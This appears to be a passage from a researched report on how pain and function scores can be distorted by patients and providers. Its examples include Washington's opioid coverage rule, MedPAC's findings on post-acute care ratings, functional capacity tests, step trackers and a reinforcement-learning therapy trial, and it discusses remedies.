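| 9 | 6 | Does simple chores, goes out a little two days a week |
| 8 | 5 | Not able to work, struggles with home responsibilities |
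| 7 | 4 | Can work limited hours |
| 6 | 4 | Can work limited hours |
| 5 | 3 | Can work a few hours a day |

Tomas, an invented warehouse worker with a back injury, starts at 8. After twelve weeks on an opioid he gets dressed, washes up and walks to a neighbour's house twice a week. That scores 6, a fall of 25%, which is too small to pass. But a man who washes up and does little else could also fairly say he struggles with home responsibilities, which scores 5, a fall of 38%, and passes. If Tomas knows the rule, he will probably say 5. His doctor, who records the score and may think the drug is helping, might also choose 5, and neither would have to lie.

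A lot can depend on that one point. The rules describe a standard taper as a weekly cut of about 10% of the original dose, which would bring Tomas to zero in about ten weeks. The department does tell doctors to send the form at least two weeks before coverage ends, so that payment doesn't stop abruptly.

The baseline score matters as much. Suppose that before treatment Tomas got dressed most mornings but did almost nothing else. His score would be 7, and he would have to reach 4, the level at which he could work limited hours. If his doctor recorded an 8 because he stayed in his pyjamas on the day of the appointment, he could pass at 5 without being able to work. The requirement for a plan to improve his capacity for work partly addresses this problem, but a plan only predicts improvement.

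A worker who receives wage benefits has a reason to avoid claiming too much improvement. Under the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries regulations, compensation ends on the date a doctor releases the worker to regular work. A 4 on the opioid form doesn't mean he can do regular work, but it indicates to the insurer, which also handles his wage claim, that he could work a few hours. Tomas can report a 5 and keep both the drug and his benefits. Someone who started at 7 can't pass without describing himself as able to work. His incentives to keep the drug and to keep his benefits conflict, which may keep his answer closer to the truth. The conflict may also lead him to give different accounts to the doctor who prescribes the drug and the doctor who certifies him unfit for work.

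The rule on dose increases is harder to get around, and it breaks the cycle in which each high score leads to a larger dose. If Tomas is at 5 and his doctor raises the dose, his score must then fall to 3. A patient who needs the increase because the old dose has stopped working may not manage that. But Tomas can make the target easier to reach by reporting a bad month just before the increase.

Doctors can also choose the scale. The definitions accept the two-question version of the Graded Chronic Pain Scale or another validated tool, such as those in the state's interagency opioid guideline. That guideline, the Washington Agency Medical Directors' Group's *Interagency Guideline on Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (2015), includes both the two-question scale and the PEG. A third of the PEG score is pain, so a patient whose pain falls enough can pass a 30% test with no change in interference.

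The form does work better than the PEG for one patient, Colin, whose PEG score improved a great deal although he was still in bed for much of the day. The form's question, like the PEG's, is about pain, but its descriptions are about what the worker does. Staying in bed for at least half the day is a 9, so a doctor who went by the descriptions would circle 9 for Colin both before and after his PEG score improved.

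### Patients who can't improve, and patients who only have to stay the same

A 30% rule is unfair to people whose bodies won't let them do more, and Washington exempts some of them. Under the Washington Administrative Code (2013), workers with catastrophic injuries don't have to show any gain in function. These are severe injuries, such as spinal cord injuries, from which physical function isn't expected to recover. The workers still need a signed treatment agreement and a stable dose, with no sign of misuse or high risk, and they must see a pain specialist before going above 120 mg of morphine (or its equivalent) a day.

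The exemption removes the function requirement without adding one for pain, so the doctor doesn't have to show that the drug helps these workers at all. That is odd, because less pain is the benefit they could most reasonably expect. The exemption also leaves out a large middle group. A roofer with a badly damaged spine who can still walk may have no better prospect of recovery than someone in a wheelchair, but whether his injury counts as catastrophic is a matter of judgment. If it doesn't, he has to show improvement every 90 days, even if his doctor expects none.

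The Washington Medical Commission, a separate body that licenses the state's doctors, is rewriting its own opioid rules. These govern what doctors may prescribe, not what the insurer pays for. The current rules require doctors to consider tapering when, among other things, a patient's function or pain gets worse. In its May 2025 statement, *Opioid Prescribing for MDs & PAs*, the commission said doctors should not force a taper just because a patient takes opioids.

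The Washington Medical Commission's *Opioid Prescribing General Provisions for MDs & PAs* (2025), the papers for an October 2025 workshop, contains several competing drafts that go further. One proposal, from a participant called WashPIP, would free doctors from any requirement to taper a patient who follows the treatment plan, has no history of misuse or adverse events, and shows "ongoing benefit and functional stability". Another would bar doctors from tapering solely to meet a guideline's threshold. The most far-reaching would make it a violation of state policy to cut the dose of a patient who is stable and has followed the plan.

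The Washington Medical Commission had planned to adopt final rules in December 2026, but it is still holding workshops. Its *7/13/2026 Rules Workshop Opioid Prescribing General Provisions for MDs and PAs* (2026) lists the twelfth workshop for 7 December.

Stability is easier to show than improvement, because the patient only has to repeat the last answer rather than claim, for example, a 30% gain. This gives someone who is slowly getting worse a reason not to mention it, so the doctor may hear about the decline late. But the stability test suits a person who has taken opioids for fifteen years and has no recorded baseline.

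The Washington Medical Commission already accepts a looser standard in one case. Doctors who take on a patient already on a high dose don't have to consult a pain specialist in the first three months if, among other conditions, the records show any one of stability, pain control or better function at that dose. If the drafts become rules, an injured worker's doctor could be free to continue an opioid that the insurer won't pay for.

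### Exaggeration on disability questionnaires

An applicant for a disability benefit gains from a bad score, and most questionnaires on pain and function have no built-in way to detect exaggeration. Each of the Roland questionnaire's 24 statements describes a problem, so anyone who wants a bad score can tick them all.

Estimates of how often people exaggerate come mostly from psychologists who assess disputed claims. Mittenberg, Patton and colleagues (2002), in *Base Rates of Malingering and Symptom Exaggeration*, surveyed American neuropsychologists about 33,531 cases they had handled in a year. The neuropsychologists thought about 30% of disability cases and 31% of chronic pain claims probably involved exaggeration or outright faking, compared with 8% of ordinary medical cases. These figures are clinicians' impressions. The rate among all claimants is probably lower, because insurers are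 more likely to send claimants they already doubt to a neuropsychologist.

*Accuracy of the Modified Somatic Perception Questionnaire and Pain Disability Index* (Bianchini, Aguerrevere and colleagues, 2014) examined an index with seven questions on how far pain disrupts areas of life such as work, family duties and self-care, each scored from 0 to 10. The study used records from 328 patients with chronic pain, sorted by whether other psychological tests suggested that they were faking, and also asked 98 students to pretend to be disabled by pain. Scores on the index separated the patients who seemed to be faking from the others, but were unrelated to how much physical damage doctors could find.

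This shows that people who exaggerate on other tests also exaggerate on a disability questionnaire, and often overdo it. It is less useful for detecting someone who adds two points to each answer. A very high score doesn't prove exaggeration either, since a frightened or depressed patient may give one honestly.

A benefit can also change function itself, as it might for the low-paid Danish workers who could get more from a pension than from a job. If a man stays at home for that reason and reports that he isn't working, his score is accurate but a poor guide to whether his treatment worked.

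### Staff ratings in rehabilitation hospitals

The largest body of evidence concerns scoring by staff, not patients. In *Payment issues in post-acute care* (2019), the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises the US Congress, examined staff ratings of patients' function at rehabilitation hospitals, nursing facilities, home health agencies and long-term care hospitals. MedPAC did not select the patients for pain, and many were recovering from strokes or other serious illnesses.

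Small differences in function scores had large effects on payment. Medicare paid rehabilitation hospitals 15% more for a stroke patient with a movement score between 30.05 and 34.25 than for one between 34.25 and 38.85. For patients receiving the most therapy, a nursing facility earned 20% more if the function score was 6 instead of 5. Staff could add that point by rating the help a patient needed with one activity as "limited assistance" instead of "supervision".

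Using 2013 data, MedPAC compared the fifth of rehabilitation hospitals that had the highest Medicare profit margins to the fifth that had the lowest. Staff had scored patients' movement on arrival on a 91-point scale, where lower scores mean more disability.

| Average movement score on arrival | Least profitable hospitals | Most profitable hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke with paralysis | 29.2 | 24.6 |
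| Stroke without paralysis | 35.3 | 29.0 |

Stroke patients without paralysis in the most profitable hospitals had almost the same score as paralysed patients in the least profitable ones. Patients at the profitable hospitals didn't seem to be sicker, since they had generally been less severely ill during the hospital stay before rehabilitation, and that stay had been shorter. Stroke patients without paralysis left rehabilitation more than two days sooner than paralysed ones, although Medicare would pay the same for both if they scored 29.

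Sorting hospitals by profit may make this look a little worse than it is. Low scores bring higher payments, so a hospital that scores strictly for an innocent reason will tend to be among the most profitable. Some in the industry told MedPAC that the differences came from staff training and resources, while others thought some hospitals were responding to the money. The figures can't establish intent, but they do show that two patients with the same movement score could be in very different condition, depending on who scored them.

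The same thing happens with pain patients in these hospitals. *Functional Outcomes for Patients With Pain Syndromes Contextualized Against National Benchmarks* describes how staff rate each self-care and mobility task from 1 to 6. The movement score on arrival helps set the payment, and the score on leaving is the main outcome. The study also measured improvement as the difference between the two. A low first score therefore brings in more money and makes the treatment look better.

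### Home health agencies

Between 2014 and 2017, home health agencies, which send nurses and therapists to patients' homes, reported that a growing share of their patients improved at bathing, walking and getting in and out of bed. Earlier studies had linked better function to less use of hospitals, so MedPAC expected hospital use to fall. Instead, the share of patients admitted to hospital stayed about the same, and the share who went to an emergency department without being admitted rose slightly.

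That comparison is suggestive at best, because someone who can now get into the bath alone may still have a heart attack. A Medicare payment experiment gives better evidence. From January 2016, agencies in nine states received bonuses or penalties that depended partly on how much their patients' function improved. Agencies everywhere had been reporting better function since Medicare began publishing star ratings, but the gains were larger in the nine states. Patients' conditions hardly changed, and measures that the agencies didn't fill in themselves, such as patients' experience of care and Medicare's spending, either didn't improve or gave mixed results.

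The scheme's outside evaluators concluded that at least part of the improvement came from changes in how agencies recorded function. Some of those changes may have been honest, since agencies that train their staff will record function more accurately.

### The same patient, scored twice

MedPAC's strongest test compared the score a patient received on leaving one provider with the score the same patient received on arriving at the next. The paired assessments were from 2017 and were made within three days of each other. MedPAC converted each provider's ratings for eating, getting in and out of a bed or chair, using the toilet and walking into a total from 0 to 50, then grouped the totals into five broad levels.

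| Patient moved from | To | Pairs of assessments | Second provider scored lower | Same level | Second provider scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation hospital | Home health | 17,930 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Long-term care hospital | Home health | 8,319 | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Nursing facility | Home health | 301,246 | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | Nursing facility | 31,164 | 58% | 32% | 10% |
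| Long-term care hospital | Nursing facility | 17,750 | 34% | 52% | 14% |

When a patient went from a rehabilitation hospital to home health, the second score was nearly always lower, and in 66% of those pairs it was lower by two levels or more. Carelessness alone would have made the second score too high about as often as too low. Home health agencies earned more for patients who arrived with poor function.

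The rating instructions do not fully explain the differences between scores. Rehabilitation hospitals and nursing facilities were supposed to record the patient at their most dependent over several days, while home health staff recorded the day of their visit. Other things being equal, the home health score should have been higher. For patients leaving long-term care hospitals, the second score should have been lower under the instructions, but the two scores for these patients agreed best when the patient went to a nursing facility.

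Some patients really will have done worse after the move. A man who could use the toilet in a hospital with grab rails and a nurse within call may not manage in his own bathroom. The change in surroundings can't account for much of the gap between rehabilitation hospitals and nursing facilities, since both are staffed institutions. But patients who go on to a nursing facility instead of home may be the ones whose recovery has stalled.

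MedPAC could partly separate the effect of payment because providers had begun to answer a second set of questions, with the same wording and instructions everywhere. Medicare used these to compare quality, not to set payments. Among patients who went from a rehabilitation hospital to a nursing facility, 44% scored lower on arrival than on leaving the hospital, compared with 58% on the older questions. On both sets, 10% scored higher on arrival. Removing the payment and the differences in wording therefore eliminated only about a quarter of the lower scores. MedPAC suspects that quality comparisons create a bias of their own, since hospitals show more improvement if patients score high on leaving, and nursing facilities do if patients score low on arrival.

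The ratings still have some value. Across all providers, patients in the lowest function group were older on average than those in the highest (78 against 73), and more of them had cognitive impairment (30% against 9%). The middle groups were harder to tell apart. Many records were also incomplete, and MedPAC had to drop about 30% of home health assessments.

### Where gaming did not show up

Nursing facilities had a reason to score patients as more disabled, but they don't appear to have done so. MedPAC found only small changes in how facilities rated daily activities between 2012 and 2017. It also cites a 2014 study by Bowblis and Brunt, who found signs that facilities inflated the amount of therapy they gave, but no evidence that they marked down patients' function.

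Therapy paid better, and facilities could easily increase it because no clinical guideline set how much a patient should have. Days in the highest-paid therapy group rose from 8% of all nursing facility days in 2000 to 62% in 2017, and therapy minutes clustered just above the minimum for each payment group. Facilities may therefore have refrained from gaming function scores only because they had an easier way to earn more.

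In 2020, Medicare closed off that route in home health by no longer basing payments to agencies on the number of therapy visits, but the payments still depend partly on function as the agency rates it (MedPAC, 2026). Payment to nursing facilities now depends on patients' characteristics, including clinical complexity, which Medicare judges partly from diagnoses that the facilities themselves document (Amaravadi, Prusynski and colleagues, 2026, *Too Sick to be True*).

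MedPAC still has doubts about the accuracy of function data from providers. In a March 2026 chapter on nursing facilities, MedPAC (2026) wrote that these concerns limited the quality measures it could use. In another chapter of the same report, MedPAC (2026) listed inaccurate patient assessments among the obstacles to comparing different kinds of provider.

The size of the reward seems to matter. Medicare also pays nursing facilities bonuses for quality, but MedPAC (2025) found that these had not changed quality since 2018 because they were too small to affect behaviour. Such small bonuses probably don't encourage cheating either. The 15% and 20% steps in the older payment rates were much larger.

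### Ways to make the ratings more honest

In 2019 MedPAC considered several remedies and had reservations about each. One was for Medicare to audit providers with unusual ratings and fine those that couldn't support them. At the time, Medicare did not check whether a patient's recorded level of function was accurate. Audits would be difficult because medical records often show how much therapy a patient had but not how well the patient could walk.

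A cleverer idea was to use the first provider's discharge score as the second provider's admission score. A rehabilitation hospital wants that score to be high and a home health agency wants it to be low, so if they had to agree on one number, each would keep the other from skewing it. A third party would settle disagreements, which could be expensive with so many patients. The method also fails when one company owns both providers.

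MedPAC also considered asking patients about their own function. Patients have no stake in the provider's income, but many in these settings are too ill or confused to fill in a questionnaire, so relatives would have to answer for them.

MedPAC objected more broadly that Medicare should be wary of basing payment on anything the provider controls. The same concern applies to Tomas's doctor, since the insurer in Washington sees only the number the doctor circled.

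### Medicare's joint replacement measure

For hip and knee replacements, Medicare does rely on patients' own answers. Since July 2024, hospitals have had to collect short questionnaires from inpatients having planned operations, in the three months before surgery and again about a year after. Medicare counts an operation as a success if the patient's 0-to-100 score rises by at least 22 points for a hip or 20 for a knee. It then calculates each hospital's success rate, adjusted for differences between patients.

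Hospitals are penalised mainly for failing to collect the data. A hospital loses part of its annual payment increase unless it has complete answers from at least half of its eligible patients. In a payment scheme that began in January 2026 and is compulsory for hospitals in selected areas, the results also affect what a hospital earns.

Patients have little reason to misreport their function, because they gain nothing by it, though someone grateful to the surgeon may give a generous score. Hospital staff can inflate the measured improvement by giving out the first questionnaire on a day when the patient is in a lot of pain, or by trying harder to follow up with patients who did well, as long as they reach half of all patients. Surgeons can also turn down people who start with good scores, because a patient who starts at 85 out of 100 can't gain 20 points. The incentive does no harm to those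 who are better off without an operation.

The two questionnaires also measure slightly different things. The hip questionnaire has four questions about daily activities and two about pain. The knee questionnaire has four about pain, two about activities and one about stiffness. A knee patient whose pain goes away can probably reach the threshold without becoming more active.

### Are pain intensity scores easier to distort?

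The main advantage of function over pain scores is that other people can check what a patient reports. If Tomas rates his pain 8, no record or witness can show that it is a 5. But if he says he doesn't get dressed in the morning, his wife knows whether that is true, and if he says he can't work, a payslip may prove otherwise. This advantage depends on asking about particular things a person does, and it largely disappears when the question is how far pain interferes with general activity.

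Patients have similar motives to misreport pain and function. Between the sixth and twelfth weeks, Tomas has to show a 30% improvement in both, and he can exaggerate both in the same appointment. Whether patients overstate or understate their symptoms depends on the treatment rule rather than the kind of score. When doctors raised doses in response to high pain scores, a patient who wanted more of the drug gained by reporting more pain, whereas a patient who has to show that the drug works gains by reporting less.

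Much of what is known about misreported pain intensity concerns individuals, such as the patients in the veterans' manual who play their pain down. But for several years, Medicare based a small part of hospitals' pay on patients' survey answers about how well staff had controlled their pain. Doctors complained that this pushed them to prescribe opioids, and Medicare dropped the questions from the payment formula from October 2017, although it said it had no evidence that they had changed prescribing. The worry was that hospitals would change treatment to please patients. With function ratings, MedPAC found that providers seemed to change what they recorded. The evidence doesn't show whether people distort pain scores or function scores more.

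Other people have more chances to manipulate a patient's function scores than pain scores. A nurse can rate how well a patient walks without asking the patient, but can't rate pain that way. When payment depends on improvement, a provider can lower the first score as well as raise the second. Vague terms such as "limited assistance" make both easier.

Payers could look for distortion in their own records. The agency that runs Medicare found therapy minutes bunched just above the payment thresholds, and MedPAC found that long-term care hospitals discharged unusually many patients just after they had stayed long enough for the hospital to earn the full rate. Washington's insurers could similarly check whether workers who started at 8 on the opioid forms report a 5 much more often than a 6. A shortage of 6s would not necessarily mean gaming, because some doctors may stop treatment when a patient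 is at 6 and never send in the form.

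## Does watching what patients do work better than asking them?

Watching what patients do works better for some purposes, but it can't replace asking them. A stopwatch, a step counter or a payslip doesn't depend on how patients describe themselves, so it can correct for faulty memory and some exaggeration. But patients still decide how hard to try in a test, whether to wear the device and whether to go back to work. None of these measures shows how much an activity hurt.

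### Why an honest patient can get two different answers

A supervised test measures capacity, which is the most someone can do when asked to try. A step counter measures usual activity, which also depends on habit, the weather and having somewhere to go. A questionnaire mostly measures felt difficulty. Suppose Tomas, the warehouse worker with a back injury, lifts a 20 kg box when a physiotherapist asks him to. At home he leaves the heavy shopping to his wife, and on a questionnaire he reports great difficulty with lifting. These findings are consistent if lifting the box hurt and he couldn't have kept doing it all morning.

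People can also do more by putting up with more pain. If a patient walks 400 metres in six minutes with his pain at 8 out of 10, and after treatment walks the same distance with his pain at 4, the test shows no change. If he instead walks 450 metres with his pain at 9, the test shows an improvement.

Observing patients during an evaluation can miss symptoms that appear later. In April 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a workshop on chronic pain and disability benefits. Kim Dupree Jones of Emory University said there that she has had patients who lifted a 10-pound weight repeatedly or climbed stairs without trouble in a disability evaluation, then had a terrible flare of symptoms two or three days afterwards. The National Academies' *Overview, Concepts, and Framing of Chronic Pain and Disability* (2025) records that she was not sure how to get around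 this. An examiner could phone the patient three days later, but would then be relying on the patient's own report.

### Timed walking and standing

The simplest tests need only a corridor or a chair. In the six-minute walk, staff record how far the patient gets. In the 30-second sit-to-stand test, they count how many times the patient can stand up from a chair. Both take a few minutes and give results that anyone can understand. Among older people, slow walking also predicts earlier death, though people may walk slowly because of heart or lung problems rather than pain.

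A single test result is imprecise. *Measurement properties of the 30-second sit-to-stand test in post COVID-19 condition* tested 150 people twice before treatment. They averaged 14.8 stands at the first visit and 15.7 at the second, but the change between visits had a standard deviation of 3.6. By the formula used earlier for the PEG, the smallest detectable change is 1.96 × 3.6, or about 7 stands. Someone who managed 15 stands would need to reach about 22 before a clinician could be confident of a real improvement. The smallest detectable change may differ for people with chronic pain.

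Eleven participants missed the test at one or more of three visits, for reasons such as dizziness, recent knee surgery or muscle pain. Those are the people whose function a clinician most needs to know about, and most of them could have filled in a questionnaire.

Patients can deliberately walk slowly in a timed test, and staff can also affect the result. A physiotherapist who says little at the first test and cheers the patient on at the second will probably record an improvement.

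### Functional capacity evaluations

A functional capacity evaluation is a much longer test that insurers and employers use to judge whether an injured worker can do a job. An examiner has the worker lift and carry increasing weights, push, kneel, climb and reach, then compares the results with what the job requires. One version, the Physical Work Performance Evaluation, has 36 tasks and takes about three and a half to five hours, including rests and preparation.

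*Aligning metrics with meaning* (2025), by researchers at Tufts University and the US National Institutes of Health, compares this version with a questionnaire, the Work Disability Functional Assessment Battery. A computer picks each question from a pool of more than 300 based on the person's earlier answers, and the questionnaire takes 15 to 25 minutes. The researchers report that physical tests and patients' own ratings of physical function often agree moderately to highly. They argue that the questionnaire covers a wider range of activities at a fraction of the cost, but they have worked with it for years, which may bias them in its favor.

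Patients and clinicians agreed less about mental health. Patients rated their mood as worse than their clinicians did, but their self-control as better. If patients had simply been exaggerating their disability, both ratings should have been worse.

Some of the physical results are fairly repeatable. Bieniek and Bethge (2014), in *The reliability of WorkWell Systems Functional Capacity Evaluation*, reviewed studies of the functional capacity evaluation most common in German rehabilitation centres and found that lifting and strength tests gave more consistent results than tests of posture and walking. Even repeatable results can be a poor guide to whether a patient can do a job. *The evolving role of physiotherapists in pre-employment screening for workplace injury prevention* describes a review of 28 work assessments. Most had limited evidence of validity, and none did moderately well or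 better on every kind of validity. Many of the tools are commercial products, so outside researchers can't examine the procedures unless they have had the training.

There is little evidence that physical tests predict a return to work. In *Functional Tests Predicting Return to Work*, Hurri, Vänni and colleagues (2023) looked for tests that an occupational health service could use with back pain patients and found seven relevant studies, all at least ten years old. According to the National Academies' *Methods and Metrics for Chronic Pain Assessment in Adults and Children* (2025), Steven George, a professor at Duke University, said at the 2025 workshop that the science behind using these evaluations to determine how far pain limits a person is dubious. He thought the evidence favoured patients' own reports, especially of how often pain interferes with their activities.

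The evaluation can also change how patients see their own ability. Schindl, Zipko and Bethge (2022), in *Reproducibility of improvements in patient-reported functional ability following functional capacity evaluation*, cite a study in which patients rated their ability significantly higher after the evaluation than before it. A man who has avoided lifting for a year may learn that he can do it safely. That is good for him, but a clinic that gives its questionnaire before and after the evaluation could mistake this gain in confidence for an effect of its treatment.

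### Can examiners tell when someone is holding back?

Examiners look for signs of effort such as a rising heart rate, a change in posture and muscles tightening in the neck or trunk. They may also repeat a test, on the theory that people find it hard to hold back by the same amount each time. In 1987 the Institute of Medicine's *Measuring Pain and Dysfunction* described a 1984 study of lifting strength that used variation between attempts to judge effort, and called the approach promising.

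Trippolini, Dijkstra and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of Clinician Rated Physical Effort Determination During Functional Capacity Evaluation*, asked 21 raters to judge effort in 18 videotaped tests of patients with chronic pain, and to judge the same videos again ten months later. The raters were more consistent when they only had to decide whether a patient was holding back than when they used a four-point scale. But consistent judgments could still be wrong, and nobody had an independent record of how hard the patients were trying to check them against.

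Even a fairly accurate examiner would wrongly suspect many honest people. Suppose 30 of 100 claimants hold back, and the examiner spots 80% of them but also suspects 20% of the others. The examiner would suspect 38 people, 14 of whom were doing their best.

An examiner may also be unable to tell why someone held back. Tomas may stop at 15 kg because he wants to stay on benefits, because he is afraid of hurting his back again, or because the last heavy lift put him in bed for two days. His face, pulse and posture could look the same in all three cases. *Functional capacity evaluations in medico-legal contexts*, a 2026 review of these tests in legal claims, warns examiners not to equate reduced or inconsistent performance with faking. It cites research in which people's confidence in their own ability was independently associated with how much they lifted.

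Money does seem to affect results on a different kind of test, which checks whether people are trying on tests of memory and attention. *A unifying theory for cognitive abnormalities in functional neurological disorders*, a review that also covers fibromyalgia, describes a study in which 96% of fibromyalgia patients who were neither receiving nor seeking disability benefits passed, compared with 65% of those who were. Some of the gap may be because sicker people are more likely to claim, and those who did badly also reported more trouble with thinking and memory.

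### Activity trackers

Trackers record ordinary days, which a test in a clinic can't do. A 1983 study described by the Institute of Medicine compared the time people said they spent out of bed with the time recorded by automatic monitors. The two were moderately correlated, but back pain patients, psychiatric inpatients and healthy volunteers all reported less time out of bed than the monitors recorded. The gap was largest for the back pain patients. The healthy volunteers had no pain to exaggerate, so ordinary memory errors probably explain part of the gap. People in pain may also remember the hours in bed more vividly than the hours spent up and about.

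But a step count is a narrow measure of function. It misses sitting at a desk, washing up or lifting a grandchild, and it is no use for someone in a wheelchair. It also counts the steps of someone pacing at night because they can't sleep. The Osijek patients reported better mood and energy, but their step counts didn't reflect this. They may have exaggerated the gains, or it may be that steps don't measure mood.

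Missing days are a practical problem. *General Innovations in Pain Management* describes a twelve-month study in which 105 patients with chronic pain received wearable devices and used them for an average of 143 days. If patients didn't wear the devices on their worst days, the average would make them look more active than they were. A claimant who wanted a low count could wear the device only on bad days, or sit still for a fortnight. The record of that fortnight would be accurate but wouldn't show the claimant's usual activity.

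Sean Mackey, a pain specialist at Stanford, told the 2025 workshop that wearables might one day give the Social Security Administration, which runs the main US disability benefits, evidence of how pain limits people in real life. He adds in the National Academies' *Emerging Research on New or Improved Methods* (2025) that no single physical marker can capture the experience of pain. Another speaker, Ming-Chih Jeffrey Kao, discussed home physiotherapy programs that use a camera to follow a patient's movements. None of the eight motion-tracking methods in common use was trained on data that included disabled people, so these methods may misread the movements of the patients who most need physiotherapy.

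### A trial that used step counts to choose treatment

John Piette of the University of Michigan and his colleagues used step counts to guide treatment. In their trial, 278 veterans with chronic back pain received ten weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy. One group was offered a 45-minute phone call with a therapist every week. For the other group, software recommended a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or a recorded message from the therapist each week.

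The software used reinforcement learning, an artificial intelligence method that tries different actions and gradually favours those followed by a higher value of a chosen number, the reward. Piette, Krein and colleagues chose pedometer steps as the reward in the trial's plan, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (2016). They preferred steps to patients' general accounts of their activity, which are prone to random error and to answers chosen to sound good. Patients read the number off the pedometer and reported it in a daily automated phone call, so the measure still relied on their honesty. According to Psychiatric News' *Artificial Intelligence May Help More Patients Access Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (2022), the calls also covered sleep, mood, pain intensity, pain interference and practice of the skills they had learned.

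Each week's walking goal was 110% of the previous week's average (Healio, 2022). A patient who averaged 3,000 steps in the first week and met every goal exactly would reach about 7,100 by the tenth. This gave patients a reason to under-report, since a lower number one week made the next week's goal easier. Patients who progressed were also supposed to move to shorter contacts, so those who enjoyed talking to the therapist had another reason to report fewer steps. Nothing suggests that patients did this, and most of them probably had little reason to, since no money was at stake.

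Neuroscience News gives the published results.

| | Software-guided therapy | Standard phone therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all ten weeks | 82% | 57% |
| Meaningful improvement in disability at six months | 37% | 19% |
| Meaningful improvement in pain intensity at six months | 29% | 17% |

The average difference between the groups on the 24-point Roland disability questionnaire was smaller than these percentages suggest. The software group did better by 0.7 points at three months and 1.2 points at six months, both below the usual estimates of the smallest important change. The trial met its aim of showing that the software-guided version was no worse, and that version took less than half the therapist time.

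The trial used step counts to guide treatment but judged success by Roland scores, so inflating their steps would not have improved patients' results. However, the trial doesn't show that steps were a good guide. The software group also had daily calls and often shorter sessions, which may be why more of them finished. To test the guidance itself, researchers would need a third group with the same calls and randomly chosen sessions.

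A later paper by Piette, Newman and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) to improve chronic pain care*, presented evidence that the software learned, meaning that it got better at raising its reward. This is useful to patients only as far as the reward reflects something they care about.

A larger 2026 trial suggests that daily reports may help without such software. It compared 11 weeks of self-directed therapy with clinician-delivered therapy in 764 veterans. Coaches sent the self-directed group weekly recorded feedback based on their daily reports of activity, pain and skill practice, according to MIMS's *Self-directed CBT a viable alternative to clinician-delivered CBT for chronic pain*. Pain interference was modestly lower in that group after four months, and ReachMD's *Self-Directed CBT-CP Outperformed Clinician-Delivered CBT in VHA Trial* (2026) reports that the difference persisted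 at six and twelve months. The self-directed patients also completed more of their sessions, as the software-guided patients had in the earlier trial.

### Return to work

Returning to work matters a great deal to many patients, and it can be checked against payroll records, which are hard to forge. But it depends on much besides their health. *Systematic review and tools appraisal of prognostic factors of return to work* drew on 78 studies and found moderate or strong evidence for 19 factors that help predict whether people with muscle and joint disorders return to work. They include the physical demands of the job, changes the employer makes to it, sleep, fear, and whether the person expects to go back. They also include answers to disability questionnaires, so asking people what they can do helps predict whether they will return to work.

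If two warehouse workers are equally injured but only one has an employer who offers a desk job for three months, that worker will probably return sooner. An insurer comparing their clinics by return to work would credit the clinic for what the employer did. Hurri and colleagues report that researchers have been advised to avoid return to work as an outcome, but it is hard to see what else could measure the success of a programme meant to get people back to work.

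Researchers also define return to work differently. The first Copenhagen trial counted people who were studying or looking for a job as able to work, while the Swiss trial of function-centred rehabilitation counted days worked. Someone who goes back for a week and then stops could count as a success under one definition and a near failure under another.

The record also leaves out how the person feels at work. The Institute of Medicine describes a group of back pain patients, 92% of whom were unemployed at the start. After treatment, 82% returned to work, but their average pain was still 77 on a scale of 0 to 150.

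To get a particular result from records of their activity, people usually have to change what they do. In 2025, Social Security generally treated earnings of $1,620 a month or more as evidence that a person who wasn't blind could do substantial work. Someone who wanted disability benefits and could earn $2,000 a month had a reason to stop at $1,600. The payslip would be correct, but it would understate what the person could do.

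### Getting answers from clinical notes

Medical notes already contain a good deal about how patients are living, and a health system could in principle use that information without sending out more forms. *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives* describes a plan to use language models to look for the three PEG topics in veterans' notes. In an early run on 6,747 notes that contained the word "pain", a model found information about pain severity in 71%, general activity in 29% and enjoyment of life in only 14%. Experts are still checking the model's results.

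A line in the notes such as "can't stand for more than ten minutes" is usually what the patient told the doctor rather than something the doctor observed, and the doctor decided whether to write it down. A clinic paid according to function would have a reason to write it down differently. The team will judge the method against PEG answers from 3,725 veterans, so the patients' own ratings remain the standard. For each topic, the method should rank a veteran with a severe score above one without a severe score at least 75% of the time. Final results are due in the first half of 2027.

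### What to do when the measures disagree

Social Security has no laboratory test for pain, so its staff check whether a claimant's statements agree with the medical evidence and other sources. This is reasonable, and it makes a lie harder to keep up. Some questionnaires allow a similar check within the answers. *Aligning metrics with meaning* explains how a computer can flag someone who reports more trouble with easy tasks than with hard ones.

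Honest people can have inconsistent results too. Tomas's file might contain a 20 kg lift, a low step count, no earnings and a questionnaire reporting severe difficulty. An official who expects all four to match may decide that he exaggerated on the questionnaire. Vincent Nibali of Social Security told the workshop that the agency instructs its staff to recognise that people with the same impairment, and even similar evidence, can have different symptoms and limits. The National Academies' *Key Challenges and Opportunities in Chronic Pain and Disability* (2025) also records another speaker's point that serious impairment can persist when pain is under control. So a low pain score doesn't contradict a low step count.

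Carole Tucker of the University of Texas Medical Branch told the workshop that patients' reports should carry more weight than observers' reports in these decisions, and that performance tests are a useful addition. NOSSCR's *Assessment of Work Related Functional Abilities Is Important in Disability Determination* summarises a 2019 National Academies report, which concluded that no single test was likely to give all the information needed. In Tomas's case, the official could ask how he felt in the two days after the lift and whether he could have done it again the next morning.
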